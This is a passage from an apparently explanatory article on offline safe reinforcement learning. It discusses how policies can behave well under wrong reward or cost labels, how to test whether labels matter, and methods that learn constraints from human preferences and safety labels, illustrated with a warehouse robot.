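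7. **Give it limited control.** Start with one robot at low speed, a tested stop button and a simple fallback such as the long aisle. Expand only if 200 trips produce at most 12 near misses. A policy exactly at the limit of 0.1 would pass this test about 3% of the time, and one with half that rate about 80% of the time. Stop early after the thirteenth near miss, or after any injury.
8. **Keep measuring.** Equipment and working habits change, and the power-station system was designed for retraining every few months. Each retrained policy is a new policy, so it goes back to step 3 with freshly reserved data.

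## Finding out whether the policy follows its labels

A policy can pass every test in that procedure even though its reward function is wrong. Offline methods keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, so if the people who produced the log behaved well, the policy may behave well under almost any reward. Its good results are then no evidence that the reward function is right, and they may not last once the policy is allowed to depart further from the logged behaviour.

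### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs with three kinds of wrong reward: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed, so that the best behaviour scored worst. The paper used five ordinary offline methods, none with a cost limit.

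The table gives results for one of these methods, ATAC, which assumes the worst about behaviour that the log doesn't cover. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, and HalfCheetah is a running robot whose episodes never end early. A score of 100 matches an expert's performance.

| Log | Logged behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
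| Hopper, average policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, average policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, average and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first log, the policies trained on the three wrong rewards all did better than the one trained on the true reward, and scored about twice as high as the logged behaviour. They also kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the log. On the second log, they still beat cloning but fell far short of the policy trained on the true reward. On the last log, they did worse than cloning.

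The result also depends on the training method. On a log from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, a policy trained with zero reward scored 76.6 with ATAC but only 2.0 with conservative Q-learning, another common method.

Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which Hopper or Walker2d fell, but only when training on wrong rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. On a Hopper log of random behaviour, the policy trained on the true reward scored 5.6, and those trained on wrong rewards scored 18 to 31. When the researchers deleted the falls for the true reward as well, its policy's score rose to 18.8, so most of the gap came from the deletion.

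For most of the methods, they also tuned the level of caution separately for each log and each reward, by running policies in the simulator and measuring the *true* reward. For the reversed reward on HalfCheetah, this always selected the most cautious of ATAC's four settings. The policies trained on wrong rewards therefore got some help from the true reward, which would not be available to a project with only a log.

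### Caution as a second constraint

Many offline methods are *pessimistic*, which means that they lower the estimated value of anything the log shows rarely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes this as

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a),$$

where the penalty Γ is large where data are thin. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody gave it a constraint:

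$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\tilde R(\tau)]\qquad\text{while keeping}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\Bigr]\le 0.$$

R̃ is the total of whatever rewards the log contains, right or wrong, and μ(s, a) is how often the log shows action a in state s. This is a CMDP in which the harm to avoid is taking actions or reaching states that the log doesn't contain. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a *survival instinct*. Unlike a cloned policy, this policy accounts for later states, so it also avoids familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

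This effect can be strong enough to keep the Hopper robot upright even when its reward is reversed. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so the reversed one penalises it, and falling at once would end the penalties. But the log no longer contains any falls, and ATAC can value an unknown future at twice the worst possible discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and a worst reward of −1 per step, staying upright forever loses at most 100, while ATAC could count a fall as a loss of 200.

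Whether a policy should stay within the log depends on how people collected the data. Li and colleagues call a log *positively biased* if every policy that stays within it and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. A log of optimal behaviour has this property. So does a log in which bad episodes end early, because a policy that avoids running out of data has to imitate the long, successful ones. In the first Hopper log, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so length can't distinguish good episodes from bad ones.

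To measure the bias, Li and colleagues divide the best possible return by its gap to the worst of the three wrong-reward policies. With 100 as the best score, the ratio is 100/(100 − 91.5) = 11.8 for the first Hopper log and 1.7 for both HalfCheetah logs. The two HalfCheetah logs have the same ratio even though the true reward adds only 8 points over the zero reward on one and 45 on the other. The gap between true and wrong labels is therefore a better measure than this ratio of whether a project's labels matter.

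### Benchmarks that barely test the reward

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already reported that training on zero or constant rewards often works as well as training on the true ones. Its later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), tested 17 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline logs. It compared training on the true reward with three trivial alternatives: training on zero reward, training on the log's average reward at every step, and acting at random. On 12 of the 17 tasks, the performance loss from using the best alternative was below the paper's 20% threshold. On one Hopper log, the policy trained on the constant reward scored 1,193, and the one trained on the true reward scored 1,152.

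Their main method, advantage-weighted regression, makes the reason easy to see. It clones each logged action with the weight

$$\exp\bigl((R-V(s))/\beta\bigr),$$

where R is the reward that followed in the log, V(s) is the average for that state and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, every weight is 1 and the method is exactly behaviour cloning. A positive constant reward gives more weight to longer episodes, so the time at which an episode ends can reveal what the designer wanted even when the rewards don't.

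A small loss can also mean that the method failed with the true reward. On HalfCheetah, training with the true reward scored 4,096 on logged data from an average policy but only 468 on logged data from an expert. The trivial rewards easily matched the score of 468, so we can learn little about the reward from that comparison.

The labels mattered most in logs with varied behaviour. In a maze where the logged agent travelled between random points, training with the true reward gave a score of 104, and training with the trivial ones gave about 56. For this reason, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built their logs by recording policies that were still learning. On a task in which a robot arm closes a box, implicit Q-learning succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% with a zero, random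 or reversed one. Li and colleagues had used the same task and method, but their log came from a scripted controller and noisy copies of it, and success ended the episode. Their success rate was 58% with the true reward and 54% with zero. The effect therefore depends on the log and the way episodes end as well as on the task.

Without a trivial baseline, comparisons between reward functions are hard to interpret. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used five methods to learn rewards for 12 D4RL tasks. The methods differed in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. All the rewards may have been good enough, or the logged data may have led to similar policies whichever reward was used.

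### Wrong costs are a different problem

Li and colleagues also argue that offline learning is intrinsically safe if the log covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within those states. To test this, they deleted every step with a cost from 16 SafetyGymnasium logs and trained ATAC on the rest, with the true rewards and no cost limit. The average cost was within the benchmark's limits on nine tasks. The best earlier method for each task met the limits on seven.

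These limits were lenient, at about 34 units of cost per episode. ATAC's lowest average cost on any task was about 17, so it would have exceeded a limit of 10 on every task. That fits the high costs that Xue and colleagues found after training without PROCO on violation-free logs.

The experiment also relied on correct cost labels to decide which steps to delete. With the contact-only cost, the same procedure would leave most near misses in the warehouse log. Taking the short aisle would then count as familiar behaviour, and caution would not keep the robot out of it.

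There is less evidence about wrong cost labels than about wrong rewards. *OSIL* (2026) presents a method that learns a cost from trajectories marked as undesirable and that still worked when some of the marks were wrong. But handling some wrong marks is much easier than handling a cost that measures the wrong thing throughout.

### How the same caution protects and conceals

The survival instinct is useful when the log is good. A hospital could train a policy on records of careful treatment without first collecting examples of harm, and a mistake in the reward might do little damage. Li and colleagues suggest collecting data so that an imperfect reward only has to change the policy slightly. They also warn that if a log contains social prejudice, relabelling it with a better reward may not remove the prejudice from the policy.

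Suppose the warehouse dispatchers had sent all 100 trips through the long aisle, so every trip has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. A learner that takes only logged actions will use the long aisle whatever the reward. The policy is safe, but the contact-only cost and the near-miss cost are both zero on every trip, so nobody can tell from the policy which one the designer wrote.

Three later changes could expose the fault:

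- **A broader log.** If the company adds 80 short trips, the contact-only cost sends the robot through the short aisle every time, as it did with the original log.
- **Less caution.** Suppose the learner guesses that the unseen short aisle has no reward and no cost, then subtracts a penalty Γ. Under a reversed reward, the long aisle scores −6. With Γ = 10, the robot still takes the long aisle, but with Γ = 5 it switches to the short one.
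- **Tuning online.** A robot that may try new actions soon finds that the short aisle earns 10. With the contact-only cost, nothing in its labels discourages it from going back.

### Retraining with replaced labels

Before relying on a reward or cost function, a project can check whether the policy responds to it:

1. Train several policies with the original labels, to see how much they differ by chance.
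2. Retrain with zero, shuffled and reversed rewards while keeping the costs. Then do the same with the costs while keeping the rewards. Keep every other setting fixed, including the degree of caution.
3. Train a plain cloning policy on the same log.
4. Compare the actions that all these policies choose in logged states set aside from training. This needs no simulator.
5. Inspect the states where the choices change, and those where they should change but don't. Repeat the test whenever the log grows or someone relaxes the caution.

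The table shows the test's results for both warehouse logs, with a limit of 0.1. These results are based on the assumptions that the estimates are exact and that a weak preference for the logged behaviour breaks ties.

| Labels used in training | Long-only log: share of short trips | Mixed log: share of short trips | Mixed log: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward and cost | 0% | 33% | 0.10 |
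| Zero reward | 0% | 33% | 0.10 |
| Reversed reward | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Zero cost | 0% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Zero reward and zero cost | 0% | 80% | 0.24 |
| None (cloning) | 0% | 80% | 0.24 |

With the long-only log, the labels have no effect on the policy. With the mixed log, both the reward and the cost affect it, but setting the reward to zero would not have shown the reward's effect. Even with zero reward, the pull towards the log raises the share of short trips until the cost reaches its limit, and the true reward leads to the same point. Only reversing the reward shows that it matters, so the test needs more than one kind of replacement.

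Reversing the cost labels may also require a new limit. Swapping the costs of near misses and clean trips gives the short aisle a cost of 0.7 and the long one a cost of 1, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.1. With a higher limit, such as 0.8, the robot would take the short aisle every time.

Shuffling the costs gives both aisles an average cost of about 0.24, but in a log of this size the two averages typically differ by about 0.1 by chance, so one shuffle is not enough. For CPQ, reversing the rewards also requires the correction for negative rewards described earlier.

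### Influence is not agreement

The test can show that a label has no effect. With the mixed log, the contact-only cost produces the same policy as a cost of zero, which is a reason to ask what the cost is for. The test can also show which decisions depend on the reward, and therefore where a mistake in the reward would matter.

This test cannot show whether the labels express what people want. When the earlier cost, which counts only half of all near misses, is replaced with zero, the robot takes the short aisle every time, so the policy does respond to that cost. Yet the policy trained on it still breaks management's limit. A lack of response doesn't show that the labels are wrong either, because even a correct reward has no effect on a policy trained on the long-only log.

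Other offline checks have a similar limit. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) compared offline scores for learned rewards with the success of real robots trained on them, across 15 reward-task combinations. The scores identified one clearly broken reward, but their correlations with success were only 0.40 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

Only people who know what they want from the robot can judge the labels. The most useful cases to show them are the ones where the retrained policies disagree, such as whether to enter the short aisle, because the choice of label changes what the robot does in those cases.

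## Using human feedback instead of written functions

If people have to judge the labels anyway, they could supply them from the start. Several recent methods replace the written reward and cost with human judgements of recorded behaviour, so nobody has to turn "too close to a worker" into a formula. But a judgement gives less information than a number for every step, so the learner has to rely on assumptions to infer the rest.

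### Kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Warehouse example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | this shift went better than that one | how much better, and whether either was safe |
| Safety label | this shift was unsafe | how unsafe |
| Unwanted example | a recording of a near miss | whether the other recordings are safe |
| Demonstration | a week of trips by a careful dispatcher | which aims and limits the dispatcher had in mind |

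Most methods interpret preferences with the *Bradley–Terry model*. Take two segments (stretches of a trajectory), x⁺ and x⁻, and let R be the total learned reward of each. The model says that people choose x⁺ with probability

$$P(x^+\succ x^-)=\sigma\bigl(R(x^+)-R(x^-)\bigr),$$

where σ again converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

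People can compare segments for harm in the same way, but comparisons alone aren't enough to enforce a cost limit. Suppose a learned cost function underestimates the cost of each step by 0.01. It predicts comparisons between segments of equal length as well as the correct function would, because the error cancels out. But over an episode of 1,000 steps, it underestimates the total cost by 10, which is the entire limit in many DSRL tests.

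Safety labels provide the missing reference point. Li and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. If that imaginary trajectory has a learned cost of zero, a person calls a trajectory with learned cost Ĉ safe with probability σ(−Ĉ).

### Learning the reward and cost first

The best-known method of this kind comes from language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons between a chatbot's answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained a reward model r on the first set and a cost model c on the second, then solved the usual constrained problem. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes its Lagrangian as

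$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(q,y)-\lambda\,(c(q,y)-\kappa)\bigr],$$

where q is the user's prompt and y the chatbot's answer. The multiplier λ adjusts during training, as before.

Asking people to judge helpfulness and safety separately makes sense if the two judgements differ. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of human judgements of chatbot answers, found no significant correlation between the learned helpfulness reward and the safety label. A single overall preference would have combined the two without anyone deciding how much each should count.

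Safe RLHF constrains the cost model's estimate, so the trained chatbot's actual cost can still exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely this is. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later variants require the constraint to hold with high confidence, compare whole distributions of cost, or skip the reinforcement learning step.

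### How errors grow over long tasks

In Safe RLHF, a complete answer counts as one decision, so an error in the cost model distorts one score. A robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, so errors add up, as with the missing 0.01. Training also favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, as it does with a critic. Dai and colleagues could counter this by collecting new prompts and answer pairs in each of three rounds, but an offline project is limited to the data in its log.

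Gong and colleagues make this argument in their 2026 paper on human feedback, and their results provide a rough test of it. They trained the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on the DSRL benchmark twice, once with the true rewards and costs and once with values from models learned from judgements. CDT met the cost limits on 21 of 38 tasks with the true values and on 12 with the learned ones. Its average reward was also lower with the learned values in all three environments.

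### PreSa's preference model

Gong and colleagues' method, PreSa (Preference and Safety Alignment), trains the policy directly on human judgements, without a reward or cost model. These judgements are preferences about how well the robot did its task, plus a safety label for each segment.

PreSa assumes that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which is how much more reward the robot could have earned from where it was. Suppose one robot delivers 6 loads in a shift when it could have delivered 12. Another starts with a nearly flat battery and delivers 4, the most it could. A model based on total reward predicts that people prefer the first shift, while one based on regret predicts the second.

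Regret is convenient because it can be written in terms of the policy alone. When training penalises departures from a reference policy π_ref, the advantage of an action under the best policy π* is

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If the best policy makes an action twice as likely as the reference policy does, the action's advantage is 0.69α. Adding up the advantages along a segment, with discounting, gives the score ψ from Gong and colleagues' earlier method for classifying trajectories. The loss for one comparison is then

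$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\psi(x^+)-\psi(x^-)\bigr).$$

Minimising this loss makes the actions in preferred segments more likely, relative to the reference policy, than those in rejected segments. The reference policy is trained to imitate the actions in the logged data.

### PreSa's safety constraint

For safety, PreSa compares each segment's score with the average score z over the data, using a separate constant β in place of α. Write u(x) = ψ(x) − z. The loss is

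$$\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\bigl[1-\sigma(u(x))\bigr]+\lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl[1-\sigma(-u(x))\bigr],$$

where λ_s and λ_u are weights. Suppose a segment has u = 2, so the policy favours its actions more than those of an average segment. If people labelled the segment safe, the loss before weighting is 1 − σ(2) = 0.12. If they labelled it unsafe, the loss is 1 − σ(−2) = 0.88.

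This loss flattens at both ends. At u = 6, an unsafe segment has a loss of almost 1, but a small change in u alters the loss only about a hundredth as much as at u = 0. This flatness limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also means that training does little to correct an unsafe segment once the policy strongly favours it.

PreSa then turns the loss into a constraint. Let y be 1 for a safe label and −1 for an unsafe one. The quantity σ(y·u(x)) works like the probability that the policy "predicts" the label correctly, and PreSa requires it to average at least δ:

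$$\min_\pi\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\sigma(\psi(x^+)-\psi(x^-))\bigr]+\nu\,\Bigl(\delta-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(y\,u(x))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The multiplier ν works the same way as λ. In practice, the second term also includes the weights. Gong and colleagues set δ to 0.95 for BulletSafetyGym and 0.9 for SafetyGymnasium.

Under the initial definition, a policy is permitted only if it reaches δ on every segment, but the version used in training requires only that the average across segments reach δ. If 20 of 100 segments are unsafe, five of those 20 could be completely misclassified and the unweighted average could still be 0.95.

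δ is not a cost limit either. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost on a circling-drone task from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, but the method does not specify which δ corresponds to which cost. The actual limit affects training only through the labels, so a company that changes its limit needs new labels.

Luck is a problem here too. If each warehouse trip is a segment, 70% of the short trips are labelled safe and 30% unsafe, although the robot did the same thing every time. No policy can classify more than 70% of the short trips correctly, so the average can't exceed 0.76. With δ = 0.95, the constraint can't be met and ν keeps rising. With the weights used for BulletSafetyGym, where unsafe segments together count ten times as much as safe ones, the robot drifts towards always taking the long aisle. Labelling whole weeks instead of trips would again reduce the effect of luck.

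### PreSa on the benchmark

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on all 38 DSRL tasks, with 10,000 pairs of segments per task. A program, rather than people, provided the feedback. It marked the segment with the higher total reward as preferred, and labelled a segment safe if its cost was within a limit scaled to the segment's length. Each cell gives the average normalised reward, with the average normalised cost in brackets.

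| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe (cloning safe trajectories) | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.18 (0.58) | 31 of 38 |
| CDT with true rewards and costs | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.42 (0.80) | 21 of 38 |
| Cloning safe segments | 0.38 (1.34) | 0.53 (2.11) | 0.10 (0.17) | 21 of 38 |
| Safe RLHF variant (CDT with learned models) | 0.32 (1.70) | 0.59 (1.49) | 0.37 (1.25) | 12 of 38 |
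| PreSa | 0.25 (1.23) | 0.41 (0.81) | 0.32 (0.51) | 31 of 38 |

PreSa is clearly safer than the Safe RLHF variant, even though that variant had extra comparisons about cost. But the paper's claim that PreSa matches or surpasses methods that use the true rewards and costs is too strong. BC-Safe earned more reward than PreSa at a lower cost in SafetyGymnasium, and more reward at about the same cost in BulletSafetyGym. PreSa had the advantage only in driving, where it earned a reward of 0.32 compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe.

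The paper's main table makes PreSa look safer than the full results do because it covers only 17 tasks. PreSa's average cost is 0.78 on the ten SafetyGymnasium tasks in that table, but 1.23 on all 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks. Most of the difference comes from two omitted tasks in which robots have speed limits, where PreSa's costs were 5.89 and 4.11.

Gong and colleagues' claim that PreSa works from much less information than the methods with true values doesn't hold for BC-Safe. BC-Safe needs only a label for whether each trajectory met the limit, and DSRL has about 2,000 trajectories per task. PreSa used 20,000 labelled segments as well as the preferences.

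The larger problem is that the program computed its judgements from the benchmark's written reward and cost functions. The results therefore show how well PreSa can recover a written function from yes-or-no answers, but not whether human judgement captures anything the function misses.

Cutting trajectories into segments creates another problem. A segment that ends just before a near miss is labelled safe, even though it may show the robot driving too fast towards a worker. This may be why cloning safe segments exceeded the limit on more tasks than cloning safe trajectories.

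### How much the preferences contribute

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tested whether a method needs preferences to be safe. One version used a small number of safety labels to filter the log, then cloned what remained. With 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, it was safe on 11, 12, 11 and 13 of 15 tasks, respectively. The full method learns a score from preferences and reserves the safety labels for deciding whether to certify the result. Reversing preference labels made the score worse but never invalidated the certificate.

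So filtering and cloning, not just the preferences, seem to account for much of the safety on these tasks. But the labels-only results were unstable. On a swimming robot, the cost ranged from 21 to 174 depending on the number of labels, and the sets of tasks that came out safe only partly overlapped between two random draws of 100 labels. With equal numbers of labels, only 9% of labels-only training runs earned certificates, compared with 11% for the full method.

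PreSa's preferences carry some safety information. When Gong and colleagues dropped every pair in which the preferred segment was unsafe, the average BulletSafetyGym cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05.

### The human driving study

Gong and colleagues also collected human judgements on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Raters gave task preferences, safety labels and general preferences in separate rounds, with the recordings in a new random order each time, so that one answer would not influence the next. Evaluators then judged the resulting trips without knowing which method had produced each one.

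| Method | Safe trips, intersection | Safe trips, U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| General preferences only | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Safe RLHF variant | 70% | 55% | 63% |

Raters also preferred PreSa for how well it completed the tasks. This is better evidence than the benchmark results, because the raters' judgements did not rely on a written function.

The study is small, with ten trips per method from each of three training runs. If that means 60 trips over both tasks, PreSa's 22-point lead over the Safe RLHF variant is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 8-point lead over general preferences is about one standard error, which is weak evidence for asking about task and safety separately. PreSa was also still unsafe on 15% of its trips, which would be unacceptable on a road.

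### What PreSa's guarantee covers

PreSa comes with a theorem about how well safety on the data carries over. Let F̂ be the average of σ(y·u(x)) over N labelled segments, and F the same average over all segments that the data source could produce. With probability at least 1 − τ,

$$|F-\hat F|\le 2\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

The term ℜ_N measures how easily the policy network could fit random labels. With 20,000 independent segments and τ = 0.05, the second term is only 0.01.

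The theorem doesn't support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy which is safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. Both averages are over segments from the same source as the feedback, and a trained policy can reach states that never appear in that source. No segment in the warehouse log crosses the loading bay, so F would be the same whether or not the robot drove across it. Also, F measures how well the policy's scores agree with the labels, not how often the robot causes harm.

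### Inferring the constraint from preferences

Li and colleagues' PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning) keeps the written reward and learns only the constraint. It starts from the observation that a Bradley–Terry model can rank trajectories perfectly and still get the average cost wrong.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 episodes have no violations, nine have a cost of 1, and one ends in a cascade with a cost of 20. The true average cost is 0.29. A model that gives the cascade a cost of 2 ranks every episode correctly, but the average cost it gives is 0.11. With a limit of 0.2, the learner would classify the behaviour as safe.

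PbCRL adds a margin m to the safety loss. For a trajectory that people labelled unsafe, the loss is −log σ(Ĉ − m) instead of −log σ(Ĉ), which pushes its learned cost further above zero. The margin is probably better understood as a safety allowance than as a way to recover the long tail of the true distribution, which is how Li and colleagues present it. They prove that it makes high learned costs more common, but any upward shift would do that, and a yes-or-no label can't show that one violation was 20 times worse than another. In their tests, a margin of 1 worked well and 2 made the policy too cautious.

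On six simulated robot tasks, PbCRL's average cost was within the limit every time, while a Safe RLHF-style cost model led to violations on five. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 40, the average cost was 37.5 with PbCRL and 50.8 with the Safe RLHF-style model.

These tests don't show that PbCRL would work from logged data. The policy learned by acting in the simulator, and it kept receiving new labels during training, which stood in for people's judgments and were again computed from the true cost. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on earlier data, the policy's cost was 22.7 on a task with a limit of 20 and 37.5 on one with a limit of 35. Training on the true cost also led to costs slightly over both limits, at 20.7 and 36.2, so the offline version's failure is modest.

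### Making an existing policy safer

A company may already have a policy that performs well but takes too many risks. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such a policy using 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. It adapts *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A log rarely contains two actions in the same state, so PREFINE uses the current policy to generate the second one.

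For a state s in a safe trajectory, the logged action is the preferred action a⁺ and the policy's own proposal is the rejected action a⁻. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\Bigr]\Bigr)-k\log\pi(a^+\mid s).$$

The last term is ordinary cloning with weight k. For unsafe trajectories, the roles are reversed, so the logged action is the rejected one. There is also no cloning term.

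Some of these comparisons are wrong because the action the policy proposes is not always worse than a safe logged action. Verma and colleagues measured the share of comparisons with contradictory safety labels on the HalfCheetah robot, and it fell only from about 70% to 62% during training. The cloning term keeps this noise from ruining the policy, and the reward collapsed without it.

PREFINE met the limits on 11 of 12 DSRL tasks. Averaged over the 12, the cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36 times the limit. The reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, a larger loss than the paper's claim to retain expert-level performance suggests. Cloning the safe trajectories alone met the limits on only six tasks, so the comparisons improved safety here, unlike in *Certified Safety Curation*.

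There are few examples, but someone has to find them. Verma and colleagues used the benchmark's true rewards and costs to pick high-reward safe trajectories and high-cost unsafe ones. In the warehouse, the same procedure would pick clean short trips as the safe examples and short trips with a near miss as the unsafe ones, and neither set would include a trip through the long aisle.

### Learning from unwanted examples

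Accident reports and complaints often exist before anyone plans to train a policy. *OSIL* and *SafeMIL* use such records as examples of unwanted behavior, alongside a larger log without reward or cost labels.

OSIL trains a cost model to give unwanted trajectories a higher total cost than trajectories from the log. It then trains a policy to imitate the logged actions while penalising actions with a high estimated future cost. The penalty grows when the policy's actions have a higher estimated future cost than the logged ones.

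Some trajectories in the log may themselves be unwanted, which would make the comparison misleading. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of trajectories. If a share α of the log is good, a random group of K trajectories contains at least one good one with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

With α = 0.25, this probability is 25% for a single trajectory and 94% for a group of ten. SafeMIL then trains a policy to imitate the logged trajectories, giving more weight to those with a low learned cost.

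Both methods can partly correct for luck. All 24 near misses in the warehouse happened in the short aisle, which accounts for only 80% of the log. A learned cost would therefore be higher for the short aisle than for the long one, even on trips without a near miss. But the scale of that cost is arbitrary, so neither method can aim for a limit of 0.1.

On six DSRL tasks, OSIL was about as safe as CDT trained on true rewards and costs. On a circling task, its safety worsened gradually as the number of unwanted examples fell from 50 to 5. OSIL relies on nearly all of the logged behavior earning high reward, because it learns the task only by cloning that behavior.

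### Inferring aims and limits from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations doesn't require people to give judgements. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour would be best. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* usually takes the reward function as known and looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up some of the available reward.

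In both cases, many answers fit the data. Suppose a careful dispatcher uses the short aisle on one trip in three. That is the best behaviour under a limit of 0.1 near misses per trip, but also under a rule, unrelated to safety, that reserves the short aisle for a third of all traffic. If the company built a fence that made the short aisle safer, the near-miss limit would allow more trips through it, while the traffic rule would still allow only a third.

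In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues keep the whole set of rewards that fit the data instead of picking one at the start. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to this set, since it makes every policy equally good. To avoid it, the learner can pick the reward that most clearly separates the expert from a policy that acts at random. Preferences add further linear constraints, which shrink the set.

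Learning from demonstrations also requires a demonstrator worth copying. A learner that treated the warehouse's original dispatchers as experts would infer that 0.24 near misses per trip is acceptable. Li and colleagues prefer comparisons because, they say, detailed expert demonstrations are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect.

### Where human feedback runs out

**The preference model may be wrong.** PreSa's formulas assume that people judge by regret, but its synthetic preferences were generated from total reward. Gong and colleagues argue that the two lead to the same best policy when rewards arrive at nearly every step. But the two can rank a particular pair of segments differently, as in the example of the robot with the flat battery. The benchmark therefore didn't test whether people judge by regret. Kim and colleagues require only that the learned reward agree with the recorded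 choices, so they need no formula for how people choose. They warn that guarantees based on such a formula may fail if people behave differently.

Gong and colleagues simulated unreliable raters by reversing safety labels at random on four tasks. PreSa stayed within the limit on all four when 10% of labels were reversed, but exceeded it on two when 30% were. But real disagreement is rarely random. If managers call every trip without contact safe, and workers call a trip unsafe when a robot passes within a metre of them, the pooled labels will mostly reflect whichever group gave more of them. The workers bear the risk and could easily be outvoted. A project can record who gave each label and apply the constraint to each group separately, which removes the need to weigh one group's judgement against another's. Management may object because the resulting policy will be more cautious.

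Labelling the 10,000 pairs in PreSa's tests would take 10,000 comparisons and 20,000 safety labels, or about 83 hours at ten seconds per judgement, for one task and one limit. Fewer pairs may be enough. On BulletSafetyGym, 2,000 pairs gave an average cost of 0.84, close to the 0.81 with all 10,000, but 100 pairs gave 2.01. If safety matters more than reward, the few hundred labels in *Certified Safety Curation* look like a better use of people's time.

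Raters can judge only the segments they are shown. Suppose a serious accident appears in one segment in 10,000. A random sample of 20,000 segments has a 14% chance of containing none, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. Even if the larger sample contains two, they barely change the average, so PreSa's constraint could be met with both misclassified. Choosing segments deliberately instead of at random helps, starting with incident reports, emergency stops and moments when the robot came close to someone. Unwanted examples are useful for the same reason. But people can't label a trip across the loading bay if the log contains none, so somebody has to foresee that danger and either write a rule for it or keep the robot out.
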